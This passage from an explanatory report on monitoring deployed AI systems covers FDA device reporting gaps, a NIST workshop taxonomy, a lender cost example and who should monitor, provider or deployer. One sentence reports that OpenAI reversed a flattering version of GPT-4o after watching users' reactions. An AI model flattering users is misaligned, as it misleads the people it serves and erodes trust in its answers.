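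Dolin and colleagues cite the widely repeated figure that 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have a monitoring plan. The figure appears to come from a 2024 paper by Muralidharan and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, which examined the FDA's public summaries of 692 devices and found that 9% contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale.

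This finding is narrower than the repeated version suggests. A company may monitor its device without mentioning it in a public summary, so the true share could be much higher than 9%. Even when a summary mentions a study, the company may not have carried it out, and a hospital may not have acted on the results. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how many companies monitor their devices, though it is good evidence that buyers and patients can rarely tell from public documents whether anyone does.

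Rao and colleagues asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers by theme, which produced a list of six kinds of monitoring, given here with examples from the invented lender.

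| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | Sensitivity on recent loans |
| Operational | The service is consistent across its infrastructure | Missed-payment records arrive on time |
| Human factors | People understand the system and find its output good | Analysts read a 12% risk correctly |
| Security | The system resists attack and misuse | Brokers aren't testing invented incomes to find one that passes |
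| Compliance | The system follows the rules that apply to it | Refused applicants get the notices they are owed |
| Large-scale impacts | The system benefits people more widely | Refusals aren't cutting a whole district off from credit |

A lender that tracks only the first of these would miss the misread scores. But a small lender can't do all six equally well, and the report doesn't rank them.

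Rao and colleagues found several problems common to all six kinds. Practitioners lack trusted methods and tools. Companies share too little information about their data, their models' components and their incidents. Systems change and grow quickly, and staff with the right skills are hard to hire. Each kind also has its own problems, such as detecting drift or keeping logs when a system runs across many computers. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance, especially on field studies and on monitoring incidents.

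The workshop report is useful evidence of the obstacles to monitoring, but it can't show how common each one is. People who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most, and a problem that comes up often in discussion may affect few organisations. The report also focuses on generative AI, and a bank that has monitored credit scores for 15 years may have less trouble finding "trusted methods" than a company that recently launched a chatbot.

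The smaller studies had similar results. More than half of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed had a process for reusing live failures as test data. Many of the FDA device reports that Babic and colleagues examined didn't even include a date. Some organisations clearly do this work, but their records are often too poor for an outsider to check it.

### Does monitoring reduce harm?

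Direct evidence that monitoring prevents harm is hard to find. Studies of monitoring methods mostly measure things that come before harm. Zhang and colleagues measured how soon an alarm sounds after a model gets worse, and Rahman and Tabassum measured how well a credit model ranks borrowers under different repair policies. Neither study measured how many patients avoided an injury or how many borrowers avoided a debt they couldn't repay.

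The case studies come closer to showing whether detecting failures reduces harm. OpenAI began reversing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it was watching users' reactions, which must have reduced the number of people exposed to it. In Michigan, a sepsis tool was switched off, but without data on patient outcomes it is unclear whether this reduced harm. Robodebt kept running for years after staff and tribunals had identified the fault, so detecting a failure reduces harm only if somebody acts on it.

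Monitoring can also do harm. A manager might switch off a life-saving alert because the cases where it prevented a deterioration look like false alarms in the records, or respond to a mistaken warning by bringing back a manual process that catches fewer cases.

An organisation can't repair a failure it hasn't noticed, and failures such as the ones at Michigan's unemployment agency can last for years. This is a strong argument for monitoring for serious failures that are easy to confirm, but it is weaker for small declines, where the measurement may be unreliable and a repair may make things worse.

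### Is it worth the cost?

A rough calculation for the lender shows why size matters. In the earlier example, a real failure costs £20,000 a month and happens about once in four years. Suppose any check of the results would detect it. Monthly checks would find the failure half a month after the outcomes first reveal it, on average, and yearly checks would take six months. Checking monthly therefore saves five and a half months of losses per failure:

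5.5 × £20,000 / 4 years = £27,500 a year

That amount could pay for a spreadsheet and part of an analyst's time, but not for a full-time specialist. A credit union with a twentieth of the loans would save about £1,400 a year. This estimate is too high, because the credit union would have only two or three defaults a month, so its monthly checks would usually miss the failure.

Critics of detailed monitoring rules can fairly argue that if the credit union had to hire a statistician, it might give up a useful model and return to a loan officer's judgement, which nobody measures. The AI Omnibus partly addresses this concern by extending simplified paperwork and lighter quality-management duties to more small and medium-sized companies. The American banking guidance goes further and generally excludes banks with assets of $30 billion or less.

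But the calculation counts only the lender's losses. It leaves out the harm to borrowers who take on debts they can't repay and to applicants whom the system wrongly refuses, which a lender has less reason to spend money on preventing. A similar calculation for a hospital or a benefits office would leave out even more, because most of the harm there falls on other people. This is the best argument for making some monitoring compulsory, because voluntary guidance leaves the decision to the organisation that pays for the checks.

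An organisation's size is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A small benefits office can cut off a family's only income, while a large bank may use a model only to decide which customers receive a leaflet. A rule based on how serious the decision is would focus effort where a failure does the most damage. It could still let small organisations use simpler methods, such as having an expert review a few random cases a month.

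### Should the provider or the deployer monitor?

The rules differ on who is responsible for testing AI systems and flagging their failures in use. The AI Act puts most of the work on the provider and gives the deployer a supporting role. American device rules also concentrate on the manufacturer. The banking guidance and M-25-21 put the responsibility on the organisation that uses the system, even if it bought the system. Rao and colleagues list this as a question that practitioners haven't settled.

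The provider has the code, the training data and the engineers who can repair the model. It can also combine evidence from many customers. A credit union with two or three defaults a month can learn almost nothing about the model's sensitivity, but if 20 similar credit unions use the same model, the provider could see about 50 defaults a month. It might then detect in a few months a failure that would take each customer years to detect on its own.

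Combined figures can hide a local failure, though. Suppose the model catches 70% of defaults at 19 of the credit unions and none at the twentieth, where a data feed has broken. Overall sensitivity is

(19 × 70% + 0%) / 20 = 66.5%

which is well within normal monthly variation. The provider also has a commercial reason not to look too hard for faults in its own product. And it may not have the outcomes, because the customers know who defaulted.

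The deployer has those outcomes, and it knows when it has changed its forms, its staff or its loan policy. Finding that Epic's sepsis model needed such different thresholds in Michigan and at Emory required each hospital's records. But a deployer may not know when the provider has changed the model, and the Federal Reserve notes that a vendor may also withhold its code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve still regards ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis of vendor models as sound practice.

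The strongest arrangement gives each task to whoever has the information for it. The deployer measures performance on its own recent cases and can stop the system. The provider compares results across customers, investigates faults in the model and warns all customers when one finds a problem that may affect others. They depend on each other because the provider needs outcomes from the deployer, and the deployer needs notice of changes.

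The AI Act doesn't fully guarantee this exchange of information. Article 72 requires the provider to analyse relevant data that deployers "may" supply, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider only where relevant. The provider's monitoring duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data from law-enforcement deployers. A lender should therefore agree the details when it buys the system. The contract could require the lender to send anonymised outcomes every month. It could also require the provider to give 30 days' notice of any planned change and to report serious faults at other customers within two working days.
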